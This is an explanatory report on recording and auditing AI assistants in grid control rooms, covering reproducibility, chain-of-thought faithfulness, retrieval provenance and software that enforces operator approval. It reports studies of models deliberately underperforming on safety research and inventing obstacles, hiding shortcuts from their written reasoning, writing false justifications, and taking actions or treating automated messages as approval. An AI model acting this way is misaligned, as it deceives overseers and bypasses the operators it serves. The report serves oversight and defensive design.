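OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list also includes an agent identifier and a readable agent name, which the application supplies. These fields help with searching, but they don't replace a separate account for the assistant. The provider field may not name the company whose model answered, because several providers accept requests in the same format and logging software can record the wrong one. The responding model and the server address are better evidence of which company it was.

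### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

An investigator who reruns a full prompt often gets a different output, even with the temperature at zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, tested this by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

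The cause begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers in these models with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a vast number of such additions for each token.

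The order of the sums changes because of batching. A server processes several requests together to save time, and the number in the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums. Repeating the whole batch gives the same results, but a user can't control what else arrives at the server. Thinking Machines showed that the same multiplication on the same data gave identical results every time, so the usual explanation, that the chip's parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order, isn't the main cause.

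Most of these differences are tiny and don't change the output. But when two possible next tokens have almost the same probability, a small rounding difference can decide which one the model picks. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, but each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the answers drifted further apart. In a control room, a similar difference could change which generator the model picks or whether it runs a study before answering.

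An output is especially hard to reproduce exactly after an emergency. Several operators may have been using the assistant at once, so their prompts were processed in large batches, while an investigator reruns the prompt a week later on a server handling few other requests.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change slowed a 26-second job to 55 seconds at first, and to 42 seconds after some improvement. A utility that runs a model on its own premises could accept that delay for advice that isn't urgent. It would also have to keep the same chips and software versions, because the method doesn't guarantee the same result on different ones. A utility that uses a hosted service usually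 can't control any of this. Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem either, since OpenTelemetry says only that it makes the same result more likely.

Reproducing an AI system's behavior requires keeping more than the model the same. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, cites data, configurations and policies as further reasons AI systems are hard to reproduce. Providers also retire old models, after which nobody outside the company can run them.

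An investigator needs to distinguish reconstructing a session from replaying it. Reconstruction puts the stored prompts, outputs and tool results in order without running the model, and it can establish what happened if the record is complete. Replay runs the model again on the saved inputs. It produces new outputs, so it can't establish what the model originally returned, and a matching answer doesn't prove that an incomplete record was right.

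Replay is still useful for other questions. If 60 of 100 runs of the saved prompt produce the same dangerous proposal, the problem is likely to recur. An investigator can also change one input, such as the line rating, and see how often the answer changes. Before any replay, the investigator must disconnect the tools and substitute stored or simulated results, because replaying the overloaded line case could otherwise send a real command to a generator.

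### What written reasoning proves

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text proves that the model wrote those steps before the answer, but it doesn't prove that the steps determined the answer or that nothing else did. Investigators will be tempted to treat it as an explanation because it often reads like one.

In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers tested this by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions and checking whether the models mentioned a hint when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong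 answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

There is good reason not to read too much into the 25% figure. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. So leaving out an influence doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. But if an out-of-date ratings table changed a proposal, an investigator can't learn that from reasoning that never mentions the table.

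Both models in the 2025 tests are now old, but the problem has continued in newer ones. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of those sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Only a comparison of coding test results exposed the difference: the model completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research, against about 16% for matching tasks framed as capabilities research.

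Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while the features of solutions associated with them became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run.

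This was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any production model. But in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. A utility or vendor therefore shouldn't penalise an assistant for what it writes in its reasoning, even when the text is embarrassing. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason. A utility that buys a model should ask the vendor whether that model was trained the same way.

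The amount of written reasoning available to log may also shrink. According to a summary of OpenAI's research in the business magazine Inc. Russia, models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra became increasingly able to solve hard problems without writing out the steps. A short chain of thought from a 2026 model may therefore mean either that the task was easy or that the model did not write out all its reasoning.

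More text doesn't always help the person or program checking it. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Exame also describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed logs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the number of logs or an explanation for the drop in detection, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In other tests, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, reasoning sometimes exposed problems that the actions alone did not. A plausible explanation can evidently mislead a reviewer as well as inform one. The British test used a model as the reviewer, so it doesn't show that human investigators would make the same mistake, but they can easily guard against it by examining the actions first.

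A control room should keep the model's written reasoning when the provider makes it available, because it can give investigators leads. If the reasoning mentions a 2019 ratings table, for example, an investigator can check whether that table was in the prompt. The control room should store the reasoning separately from the answer, under a label such as "model-generated reasoning, not verified as the cause of the output", and note whether it is the original or a summary, since some providers return only a summary. It should also record whether the operator could read the reasoning at the time, because it may have influenced the decision to approve. If someone asks the model for an explanation after an incident, that explanation should go in a separate entry with its own timestamp, outside the record of the original session.

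### A record of the overloaded line

The table below applies these fields to the overloaded line. The assistant is in advisory mode, and software sends the new setting to the plant after the operator approves it. The line is L2, the generator is G7, and the parallel line tripped at 14:05:02. All names, times and identifiers are invented. Every entry belongs to trace 2217, and the assistant has its own account, Assistant 1.

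| Step | Parent | Time | Event | Saved content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 14:06:10 | Operator's question | Desk 3: "L2 at 212. Get it under 200." |
| 2 | 1 | 14:06:11 to 14:06:14 | First model call | Full prompt, with system instructions version 14 and nothing cut. L2 at 212 MW, G7 at 310 MW. Exact model version. Temperature 0. Output: request for a study of G7's effect on L2 |
| 3 | 2 | 14:06:14 | **Study refused** | Proposed input: network snapshot from 14:00:00. Rule 7, version 3: the snapshot must be later than the last breaker operation, at 14:05:02. Nothing ran. Message to the model: use a later snapshot |
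| 4 | 3 | 14:06:15 to 14:06:17 | Second model call | Full prompt, now with the refusal message. Output: request for the same study with the 14:06:00 snapshot |
| 5 | 4 | 14:06:17 to 14:06:29 | Study run | Validation changed no inputs. Result: L2 falls by 0.35 MW for each megawatt off G7. No errors or retries |
| 6 | 5 | 14:06:29 to 14:06:34 | Third model call | Full prompt with the study result. Raw output: set G7 to 270 MW, a reduction of 40 MW; expected flow on L2, 198 MW. Reasoning stored separately and labelled |
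| 7 | 6 | 14:06:35 | Proposal on screen | Displayed text in full. Reasoning not shown |
| 8 | 7 | 14:07:50 | Operator approves | Link to the approval entry |
| 9 | 8 | 14:07:51 | Command sent | Set G7 to 270 MW. Command C-5581, from Assistant 1 for the operator at desk 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 14:07:52 | SCADA event | Plant acknowledges C-5581 |
| 11 | 10 | 14:12:00 | Measured response | G7 at 270 MW, L2 at 198 MW |

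An investigator can start from command C-5581 in the SCADA log and follow the parent steps back to the operator's question. The approval at step 8 followed a proposal based on a study of the network after the trip, which an investigator could not determine from the conventional records in the first version of this example.

The refusal at step 3 shows that the model first chose an out-of-date snapshot. Without that entry, the assistant would appear to have chosen correctly by itself. The investigator can also find out what the refusal prevented, because the study is conventional software that can run again on the saved 14:00 snapshot. Suppose it gives a factor of 0.20, since the parallel line was then still carrying part of the flow. The assistant would have calculated that it needed a much larger reduction:

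12 MW ÷ 0.20 = 60 MW

On the actual network, a 60 MW reduction would have brought L2 to 212 − (0.35 × 60) = 191 MW. The line would have been safe, but the plant would have lost 20 MW more than under the 40 MW proposal. On another network, the same mistake could leave a line overloaded. If the same refusal appears in dozens of sessions, the developers should change how the assistant chooses snapshots rather than rely on the rule to catch the error each time.

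The record doesn't establish why the model chose G7 over other generators. If the model wrote that G7 was the cheapest to lower, the investigator can check whether the prompt contained any prices. If it didn't, the record doesn't support that explanation. The investigator can also replay the first model call, with the tools disconnected and the generators listed in a different order, to see whether the model tends to pick the first one listed.

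## Tracing an answer to its documents and measurements

A complete prompt trail contains every word the model received, but the words alone don't show where they came from. A line such as "L2 normal limit: 200 MW" could come from the current ratings procedure, last year's version or an old training handout. Retrieval provenance is the record of which documents and measurements reached the model, in which version and as of what time.

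A citation differs from the provenance record because the model writes it as part of the answer. The model can name the wrong source for a claim, just as it can get a number wrong. Ordinary software writes the provenance record while assembling the prompt, so the record doesn't depend on the model's account. If the assistant received five passages and cited only one, the provenance record still lists all five.

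### A correct citation to an old limit

Suppose the utility lists its line limits in procedure OP-114. Revision 6 gives line L2 a normal limit of 215 MW. Engineers find that the line hangs lower than they assumed, and revision 7, in force from 1 June, cuts the limit to 200 MW. On 10 June the parallel line trips, L2 rises to 212 MW, and the operator asks whether L2 is overloaded. The retrieval step finds the outdated revision 6, and the assistant answers, "No. L2 is at 212 MW, 3 MW below its normal limit of 215 MW (OP-114, section 4.2)."

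The subtraction is correct, and section 4.2 of revision 6 does give 215 MW, as cited. But L2 is 12 MW over its actual limit, and an operator who trusts the answer loses part of the 30 minutes available to bring it down.

A reviewer could also misidentify the cause of the error, because the citation gives no revision number. Someone who opens OP-114 the next day finds 200 MW in section 4.2 and may conclude that the model made up the 215. The actual fault, a search that returned an old procedure, needs quite a different fix.

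### What to store at each step of retrieval

The query an assistant uses to retrieve documents may differ a good deal from what the operator typed. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all the search queries the models wrote from them had fewer than 15. When a model searched several times for one answer, its later queries drew more of their terms from earlier results. These were web searches, but an assistant that rewrites questions for a procedure library could also drop a word such as "current", so the log should record the query as sent.

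The search runs against an index, which software builds in advance by computing an embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) for each passage in the library. The index is a copy, so a new revision of a document can't reach the model until someone updates the index.

To rank the passages, software computes an embedding for the query and compares it with each passage, often by cosine similarity:

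similarity = (q · p) ÷ (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the query and the passage, and a result close to 1 means that the two texts are close in meaning. The measure is poor at telling revisions apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy revised to change a period from 30 days to 60. Both versions score almost the same against a question about the period, and so would two versions of section 4.2 that differ only in whether they say "215" or "200".

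*VersionRAG* (2025) illustrates the problem with a question about version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming platform. Ordinary retrieval returned passages from three versions, which gave conflicting information about whether a function was still recommended for use. The paper's method tracks how documents change and searches by version. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that this method reached 90% accuracy on a test set of such questions, against 58% for ordinary retrieval.

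An investigator needs a record of the passages that went into the prompt and of those that the search found but software left out.

| Step | What to store | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Exact text, filters and time | Whether the search was limited to procedures in force |
| Index | Version, build time and embedding model | Whether revision 7 was searchable at all |
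| Ranking | Rank and score of each passage found | Whether revision 7 came below revision 6 |
| Insertion | Document identifier, revision, effective dates and passage hash | Exactly which text reached the model |
| Omission | The same fields for passages found but left out, with the reason | Whether a better passage was available |

A passage hash works like the checksum of a model file. It reveals unannounced edits, such as when someone corrects a figure in a procedure without changing the revision number. The hash can confirm that a saved passage is the original but can't restore a lost one, so the utility also has to keep the text of old revisions.

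In the OP-114 case, two fields expose the error at once. The inserted passage has revision number 6 and an effective period that ended on 31 May, while the question dates from 10 June. The other fields show how it happened:

| Finding in the record | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The index dates from 30 May and has no revision 7 | Nobody updated the index | Update it whenever a procedure changes |
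| Revision 7 ranked sixth, and only five passages went into the prompt | The search preferred the old text | Remove superseded revisions before ranking |
| The prompt held both revisions, without dates | The model couldn't tell which one applied | Insert the revision and dates with each passage |
| The prompt held both revisions, with dates | The model used the wrong one | Keep superseded text out of the prompt, and test the model on conflicting revisions |

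Software can compare the dates before the model runs and reject any passage that isn't in force. This is more reliable than the simpler rule of choosing the newest revision, because utilities often publish a procedure before it takes effect. On 31 May, for example, revision 6 was still the correct source.

### Live measurements

A procedure may stay the same for months, while the flow on L2 changes every few seconds. Each measurement in the prompt therefore needs fields that documents don't have.

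The log must record when each measurement was taken and when it arrived. A reading taken at 14:06:00 might reach the control room at 14:06:04. If the communication link then fails, the last value can stay in the system for an hour, and without these times it would look like a new reading.

The log should also keep each value's quality flag, the label that field devices or SCADA use to mark a value as good, doubtful, out of date or entered by hand. A draft of NERC's *TOP-010-1* (2015) called on the organisations that run transmission networks to set criteria for judging the quality of real-time data. NERC's *Technical Rationale TOP-010-1(i)* lists values outside a prescribed range among the problems such criteria can identify. In its order on the standard, FERC, the US federal energy regulator, recorded NERC's explanation that operators would also receive indications of data quality. But if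 the operator's screen shows the warning as a colour or symbol beside a number, software can easily drop it when copying the number into a prompt. The log should therefore show whether the model received the flag.

The record has to show whether the value was measured or estimated, because the two can fall on opposite sides of a limit. The meter on L2 might read 201 MW while the state estimator gives 198 MW.

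An estimate or study result also depends on the network model, meaning the lines and breakers that the software treated as in service. GridMind, the Argonne prototype, stores a starting version of the model and a time-ordered log of every later change, such as an outage or a shift in load. Jin and colleagues describe how its contingency agent checks this log before reusing an earlier solution. An investigator could use the starting version and the log to rebuild the model as it stood at any moment in the session.

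The session record should contain a copy of each value, not just a pointer to the historian. Many historians discard small changes, so a later search for the flow at 14:06 might return a slightly different number from the one in the prompt. The time and unit can also get lost on the way to the operator. This is one reason the system Mylonas and colleagues built uses software, not the model, to put numbers into answers.

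### Two clocks for each fact

Every fact needs two timestamps: when it was true in the world, and when the system had it. Database designers call these valid time and transaction time. (Keeping the clocks of different machines in agreement is a separate problem.)

Each measurement needs one timestamp for when it was taken and another for when the archive recorded it, because values are sometimes corrected later. Suppose the meter reports 212 MW for 14:06:00. At 15:30, technicians discover that it was reading low and change the archived value to 218 MW. The next day, an investigator looks up the flow at 14:06, finds 218 MW and concludes that the assistant misreported it. With both timestamps, the investigator can look up the value that the archive held at 14:06:11 for the flow at 14:06:00. That value is 212 MW, so the assistant repeated its input correctly and the meter was at fault. This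 only works if the archive adds the correction as a new entry and keeps the old one.

The same method applies to OP-114. Suppose revision 7 took effect on 1 June, staff uploaded it to the document library on 3 June, and the next index update included it on 15 June. On 2 June the assistant could not have found the revision because whoever was responsible for the procedure had not yet got it into the library. On 10 June the assistant still could not have found it because the team that maintains the search had not yet updated the index. If the log recorded only the effective date, a reviewer could tell that the assistant used an old limit on both days, but not who was responsible for each delay.

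### Drawing the chain

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, gives a general way to describe such chains, using three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a measurement or one revision of a procedure. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. Revisions 6 and 7 are separate entities, with a link recording that 7 is a revision of 6.

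*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended this model to AI agents. It added types for the prompt, the AI model, each call to that model, its response and each tool run, and linked them to the ordinary data and programs around them. A user can then ask what input led to a decision, or which later results an error affected.

The test case was a metal 3D-printing workflow at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each printed layer, a physics simulation scores the options for the next one and a language model chooses among them. Each choice affects the following layer, so one error can spread through the whole part. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. A control room has a similar chain of measurements, calculations and decisions, but its operators can interrupt it by rejecting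 a proposal.

The wrong answer about L2 would look like this:

```
Answer: "No. L2 is at 212 MW, 3 MW below its limit"      entity
|-- attributed to: Assistant 1                           agent
|   `-- acting for: operator at desk 3                   agent
`-- generated by: model call, 14:06:11 to 14:06:14       activity
    |-- used: model, exact version                       entity
    `-- used: prompt, full text                          entity
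        |-- derived from: operator's question            entity
        |-- derived from: OP-114 s. 4.2, revision 6      entity
        |   `-- revised as: revision 7, from 1 June      entity
        `-- derived from: L2 flow, 212 MW, 14:06:00      entity
            `-- generated by: SCADA scan                 activity
```

An investigator can trace the chain from the answer back to revision 6. Tracing forward from revision 6 may be more useful to the utility, because staff can find every prompt since 1 June that contained the old limit, then check the answers and any actions that followed.

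However, the chain proves only that revision 6 was in the prompt when the model answered, not that the answer depended on it. W3C illustrates this difference with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it.

### How often sources support the claims

Checking whether a cited source supports a claim is the easier test, because it needs only the claim and the source. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models use web search to write research reports answering 130 questions. Another model, calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, then judged whether each cited page supported the facts attributed to it. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts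 in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

As the limit on searching rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The scoring was strict, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. Newer models have also replaced those in the test. The exact percentages may therefore be too low for an assistant in late 2026, but these factors are less likely to explain the decline within each model, since the scoring stayed the same. That decline is a reason to give an assistant the two or three procedures that apply rather than thirty that might.

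Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Because results depend so much on the questions and the scoring, a utility can't use any of these figures as its own assistant's error rate. It could instead have engineers check a few hundred of the assistant's citations against the utility's procedures.

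Amani and colleagues also broke the chatbots' answers into claims and looked for support in every page the search had returned. The citation next to the claim supported 30% to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% had support only in uncited pages. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any page. The model may have known some of these facts from training, so a matching uncited page doesn't prove that the model used it. Still, an investigator who read only the cited pages would miss a large share of the possible sources and could find the rest only in the provenance record.

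### Whether the model relied on them

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the statement. For example, a citation would be correct but not faithful if a model stated from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then attached a passage that happened to agree.

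To test for this, they added short phrases from a model's answers to other passages and asked the questions again. The model, Command R+, cited up to 57% of the altered passages. They tested only one model and did not measure how often it would have cited those passages without the added phrases.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with this control. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead. The added words drew the citation for 9% to 15% of claims across three sets of questions answered from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set that used web pages. Three versions of the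 model that other teams had trained to search did no better overall.

The control also showed that this kind of test can easily mislead. When the researchers planted the words in passages that the answer already cited for another claim, the model cited 79% to 90% of those passages. It had cited all of them without the planted words, so the high figure reflected only how the researchers chose the passages.

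The newer study used a much smaller model and stricter scoring, so its lower rates don't show that models have improved. Even these rates show that matching words can lead a model to cite a source. Two revisions of a procedure share nearly all their words, so a model might well take a limit from revision 7 and cite revision 6, although neither study tested this.

A more direct test removes a piece of information and checks whether the answer changes. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 11 leading commercial models, using 1,708 general-knowledge questions that each came with an answer suggested by the user. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four tries when it was removed. The researchers also asked each model to end its response by naming any information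 it had relied on.

They scored these statements by balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often a model named a suggestion that had mattered, and how often it left out one that hadn't. GPT-5.5 did best. It named 55% of the influential suggestions and correctly left out 77% of the others:

(0.55 + 0.77) ÷ 2 = 0.66

A model that never named anything would score 0.50, and most models scored close to that. Claude Opus 5.5 named the suggestion in 10% of the cases where it had mattered, and GPT-6.1-sol did so in 17%.

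These were suggestions from users, not retrieved passages, but operators make suggestions too. If an operator types "L2's limit is 215, isn't it?" and the assistant agrees, the reply may look like independent confirmation when it only repeats the question. The evidence on passages comes from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, which made the opposite mistake and often credited a passage that had made no difference. Training on the results of removal tests raised its score on passages from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Training can therefore make a model's statements about its sources more accurate, but a trained model still makes errors, so its statements can't replace removal tests.

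The model's written reasoning, when used as evidence, has the same weakness. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes removing news articles one at a time from a forecasting model's prompt. The removal moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning didn't change.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) combines removal with citations to sort passages into four groups: cited and influential, cited but not influential, influential but uncited, and neither. In its worked example, the citations passed an ordinary check, yet one cited passage had little effect on the answer and seven uncited ones did affect it. The number seven needs some caution, because the method sets its threshold separately for each question so that about half the passages count as influential. The test also requires many model runs. With ten passages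 it takes eleven, one with everything and one without each passage, and the team didn't run it on their full set of 7,405 questions. Eleven runs are easily manageable when investigating a single incident.

For the L2 answer, an investigator could replay the saved prompt 20 times, and then 20 more times with section 4.2 taken from revision 7 instead of revision 6. If "no overload" appears 19 times with the old text and never with the new, the old text very probably misled the assistant. The investigator could also remove the passage without replacing it, to test whether the 215 MW could have come from anywhere else. If the number still appears, another passage may contain the old limit, such as a training handout that quotes revision 6. Removing either document alone would then change nothing, so the investigator would have to remove both.

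## Operator approval and its enforcement outside the model

In the record of the overloaded line, software sent the new setting to the plant only after the operator had approved it. An enforcement layer is ordinary software outside the model that checks each proposed tool call and can refuse it, so it blocks a command without an approval even if the model requests it. This is a stronger safeguard than a system instruction such as "Always ask the operator before changing a generator's output," which the model would usually follow but might not always.

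### Why an instruction to ask first is weaker

An instruction in the prompt to get operator approval makes the model more likely to ask, but the model can still produce a tool call without asking. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" policies and advises against relying on them when ordinary software could enforce the same rule.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which instructing a model to seek approval reduced unauthorised transactions but did not eliminate them. The tests were set in realistic workplace software, and a confirmation policy in the prompt listed the actions, such as purchases, for which the model had to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, the share of relevant tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 6.8% to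 4.3%. OpenAI deliberately made these tests confusing, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

Other tests also found that rules in the prompt reduce violations but don't eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 carried out forbidden calls in more than 98% of threat episodes when it had no policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its prompt. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding rules to the prompt cut violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases. That test withheld facts the models needed to apply the rules, which also happens in practice. An instruction to ask before operating equipment under repair is little use if the prompt doesn't list the repairs, but enforcement software can look up the list.

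The same instruction can even make one model less compliant. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had two models draft responses to 200 real computer-security incidents at a financial institution. Some actions, such as disconnecting a machine from the network, required approval. Adding the written policy to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break the rules much more often, while GPT-5.2 broke them slightly less often. Rule-checking software then removed 466 unapproved actions from the plans without lowering their coverage of the steps human analysts had taken.

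A model that asks for permission may still act on a reply that isn't a valid approval. OpenAI reports that in simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its written reasoning. An enforcement layer avoids this problem by accepting approvals only from the operator's signed-in account, through a channel the model can't write to.

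### Select-before-operate

Control rooms already have a way to check a command before equipment moves. Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations* describes it for DNP3, a protocol that many utilities use to communicate with field equipment:

1. The control-room software sends a "select" message that names the device to operate and contains every setting for the command.
2. The field unit sends back an exact copy, and the control-room software compares the two.
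3. If they match, the software sends the same content again as an "operate" message.
4. The field unit acts only if this message matches the original selection, and then confirms the operation.

The selection also starts a timer. The field unit refuses the operate message with status code 1 if it arrives too late, or code 2 if there was no matching selection, so an investigator can tell the two cases apart. According to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), the field unit sets the time limit and can handle only one select-and-operate sequence at a time.

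IEC 61850, a family of standards for substation communication, has a similar arrangement. According to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*, only the client that selected a device may operate it, and the device rejects requests from any other client. Schneider Electric's *Control Models* describes an optional further message in which the device reports whether the operation succeeded.

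Both protocols also allow direct operation, which skips the selection step and reduces network traffic. It is the default in the TOP Server software, so engineers who connect an assistant need to check which setting applies. Software Toolbox warns that the reply to a direct command doesn't guarantee that the equipment carried it out.

A utility may make a particular person responsible for select-before-operate. The use case *As-Build Equipment Installation/Commissioning* assigns this procedure for a circuit breaker to the network operator. But the protocol's messages don't show whether a person or a program sent them. In TOP Server, one write request from another program can start the whole sequence, so an assistant with permission to write could select and operate a breaker without anyone's approval. Select-before-operate guards against garbled and mismatched commands, but a person's approval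 has to be checked before the sequence starts.

### An enforcement layer for a model of the Greek grid

Mylonas and colleagues built a system that puts such a check between a language model and a digital twin of the Greek transmission network. Every model output must be either a tool request or a final answer. The software treats both as data and never runs them as code.

Before running a tool the model requests, the software checks that the tool is one of the nine permitted and that the inputs are valid, so a request with an impossible timestamp fails. The software also limits the model to five steps per question, counting both turns and attempted tool calls, and then requires a final answer.

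When the model requests one of the three tools that need approval, the software holds the call and issues an approval token, a single-use code tied to the user, the session, the tool and the exact inputs. An approval to simulate the loss of one line doesn't permit simulating the loss of another. The token expires after 300 seconds by default. If two copies of the same approval arrive together, only one works, so a duplicate can't repeat the action.

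The operator approves each tool call with a control in the dashboard, not by typing in the conversation, so a sentence in the prompt such as "the shift supervisor has already agreed" can't release the call. The log records the approval and the completed action as separate events, along with rejected and expired approval tokens.

The same layer controls the numbers in an answer. After a tool runs, the software stores each result with its unit, time and source, and gives it an identifier such as F1. The model may refer to a result only by its identifier. For the overloaded line, it would write "L2 is at F1, above its limit of F2", and the software would show the operator "L2 is at 212 MW, above its limit of 200 MW". If the model types a number itself, the software withholds the answer and displays a standard summary of the results instead. The model still writes the words around the numbers,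 so it could write "below" instead of "above".

### What the tests found

The researchers wrote 118 tasks in ten categories, including data requests, simulations, missing data, failed services and adversarial inputs. In the main test they ran each task five times with Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small open model, for 590 runs. They then ran the tasks three times with each of four models, for 1,416 runs. Scoring software checked the audit log of every run instead of relying on the model's description of what it had done.

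Mistral-Nemo completed 93.7% of the tasks in the main test. The layer enforced its four rules on every run of both tests, including the main test's 70 adversarial runs, though clean runs cannot prove that a failure is impossible. The rules permitted only listed tools, at most five steps, gated actions only with approval, and only software-inserted numbers in the results. Of the adversarial runs, 64 fully met the success criterion. The checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the model took nearly two seconds.

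Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1% across the four models, and none of them breached the rules. A higher temperature led to more wrong tool choices but no breaches. A utility with a layer like this could replace its model and keep these four protections, though it would have to test how useful the new model is.

The researchers also ran the tasks three times without the layer, and three times with a simple rule-based program in place of the model:

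| Result over 354 runs | Model and layer | Model without the layer | Layer with a rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unauthorised action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Runs over the five-step limit | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Answers with supported numbers | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Correct tool choice on routine tasks | 180 of 186 | 177 of 186 | 144 of 186 |
| Routine tasks completed | 172 of 186 | 88 of 186 | 144 of 186 |

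All 45 runs that needed approval went ahead without it when nothing outside the model held the tool call. This result doesn't measure how often the same model would have obeyed a written instruction to wait. The rule-based program kept every rule but couldn't handle requests that needed two tools. The model therefore added flexibility, while compliance with the safety rules depended on the enforcement layer.

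In separate tests, the team switched off individual parts of the layer:

| Part switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| Argument checks | 18 of 36 malformed requests went ahead |
| Permitted-tool list | All 9 attempts to use an unlisted tool passed the check |
| Approval gate | All 45 requests that needed approval ran |
| Five-step limit | 33 of 78 runs exceeded it, and the longest made 14 calls |
| Final check on numbers | 1 of 132 answers contained an unsupported number |
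| Final check and standard summaries of results | 9 of 132 answers contained an unsupported number |

The nine attempts to use unlisted tools then failed because those tools didn't exist, but a harmless hidden tool the researchers had planted did run. Switching off one of the first four parts didn't weaken the protections from the others, but none of them made up for the missing one. The last two rows also help interpret the figure of 107 supported answers. The researchers got that figure after removing the number identifiers, the summaries and the execution checks together, so no single part explains the whole loss.

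### What a valid approval can miss

In three of 60 ordinary proposals that needed approval, the task called for simulating the loss of two lines, but the model named only one. The gate correctly held all three proposals. If an operator had then approved one without noticing the missing line, the token would have been valid and the software would have run exactly what the operator approved, which was the wrong simulation. An investigator needs the original request to find this kind of error, because the execution matches the proposal.

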